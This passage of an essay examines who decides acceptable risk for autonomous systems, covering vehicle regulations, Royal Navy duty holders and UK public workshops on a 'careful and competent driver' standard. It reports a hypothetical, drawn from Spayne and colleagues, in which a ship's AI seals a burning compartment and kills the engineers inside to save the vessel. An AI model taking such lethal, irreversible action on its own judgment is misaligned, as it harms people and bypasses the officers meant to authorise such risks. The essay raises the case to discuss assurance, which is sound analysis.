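| Automated Vehicles Act | Behaviour in tests, then performance on the road | The vehicle drives as safely as a careful and competent person | The Secretary of State |
| UN regulations | Test results, then performance on the road | The system poses no unreasonable risk | The national authority |
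| UL 4600 | Whatever the safety case relies on | The vehicle is acceptably safe, taking every required topic into account | The developer and an independent assessor |

In every row, somebody has to interpret a word such as "grossly", "careful" or "unreasonable". Using words instead of a number leaves more of the decision until the approver has seen the system. This helps if the system has an unusual fault, but it is dangerous if the approver is under pressure to say yes.

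### Officers who own a risk

*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes the Royal Navy's "duty holders", the officers who decide whether to accept a risk to life. The UK Ministry of Defence created the role after the Nimrod review, and it settles who accepts such risks more directly than the ministry's newer directive on dependable AI, JSP 936. A duty holder tries to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable and personally authorises those that remain. The more severe the risk to life, the more senior the officer has to be. A ship's commanding officer can accept minor risks but has to refer major ones to a more senior officer, except in an emergency.

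Duty holders may also depart from normal safety rules for "military gain", a benefit outside safety of the kind that Menon and Alexander think reasonable practicability can't take into account. The Navy handles this by requiring someone with enough authority to take responsibility for the exception.

Spayne and colleagues think that autonomy disrupts this arrangement. The Navy certifies equipment as safe to operate and separately trains people to operate it safely, but an autonomous system does some of the operating itself. They imagine a fire on a ship controlled by an AI. The AI calculates that the engineers in the compartment cannot put out the fire or escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and removes the oxygen, which kills the engineers and saves the ship. A chief engineer might or might not have made the same decision, but could have explained it in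 court.

With the AI system, a duty holder would have to accept this kind of decision before anyone knew which engineers would be in the compartment. Spayne and colleagues propose a third kind of assurance, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely", and they expect that some systems will never get it. Naming a responsible officer makes it clear whom to blame but doesn't give the engineers a say. Civilians near a battlefield have even less say, since they are outside the chain of command and, as Menon and Alexander point out, may not know that anyone is using autonomous systems.

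### Letting the public choose

Developers know their systems best, but they gain from a lenient risk threshold. Ministers answer to Parliament, but they may also want to attract an industry. Some people have therefore asked the public directly what level of risk is acceptable.

The most relevant recent study is the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Researchers held six workshops in Leicester, in Stirling and for people from villages around Acle in Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. The 84 participants questioned experts, discussed road scenarios and sorted different kinds of evidence. Before and after the workshops, the researchers asked whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging the safety of automated vehicles:

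| Answer | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support nearly doubled, mostly because fewer people were unsure. But the organisers had shown participants a chart in which the careful and competent driver was a "golden standard", well above the average driver. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may have encouraged more support than the words alone would have.

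It also isn't clear that everyone supported the same threshold. Some participants thought the standard should match that of the top 5% of drivers, while one thought that half of all drivers already met it. The researchers recommend defining it as the standard of only the very best drivers. The government's draft describes it as higher than the average driver's, which is a much weaker requirement. If a minister approved a car that drove slightly better than average, many of the people who had supported the threshold could fairly complain that they had agreed to a higher one.

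The organisers showed participants how many people are killed or seriously injured on British roads, but this did little to reduce disagreement, which was mostly about what the number meant. Those who already thought most drivers were careful tended to find it proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who distrusted drivers thought it was high. A few people did change their minds, including one who remembered how often she heard about accidents on a local road.

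Participants, who had spent a session discussing the threshold, agreed more about who should be in charge. They wanted the government to set the standard and were reluctant to let developers set their own or check their own performance. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose safety results from real roads, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. The sample was small and didn't represent the country, and the department that would apply the standard had paid for the research.

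The workshop for rural non-drivers drew 11 people and was the only one to miss its target of 12 to 15, partly because the journey to the venue in Norwich put some villagers off. People who can't drive and live far from a bus route are among the hardest to consult, though they may have more to gain from driverless cars than anyone else.

Another study shows that people may endorse unworkable principles if researchers don't ask about the trade-offs. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund reports a survey of more than 2,000 people, along with two workshops, about how a self-driving bus should behave in a city. Participants broadly supported several "red lines", including that self-driving vehicles should not take risks to save time or reduce cost. Taken literally, this would rule out running the bus at all, because all driving involves some risk and the bus is meant to get people somewhere faster than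 walking. It also contradicts reasonable practicability, which allows an employer to leave out a safety measure that costs far too much. The respondents probably meant that a company shouldn't compromise safety to save time or money, and most regulators would agree, but this doesn't tell a regulator which compromises are unacceptable.

A more useful question would include the price. If each of the 2,000 robotaxis with the optional sensor gave 20 rides a day for five years, the £10 million cost would be spread over 73 million rides, adding about 14p to each fare. Residents could discuss whether 14p a ride is too much to pay for preventing two deaths. Passengers would pay the 14p, but most of the protection would go to children crossing the road, so the organisers would also have to decide how many passengers to invite and who should speak for the children.
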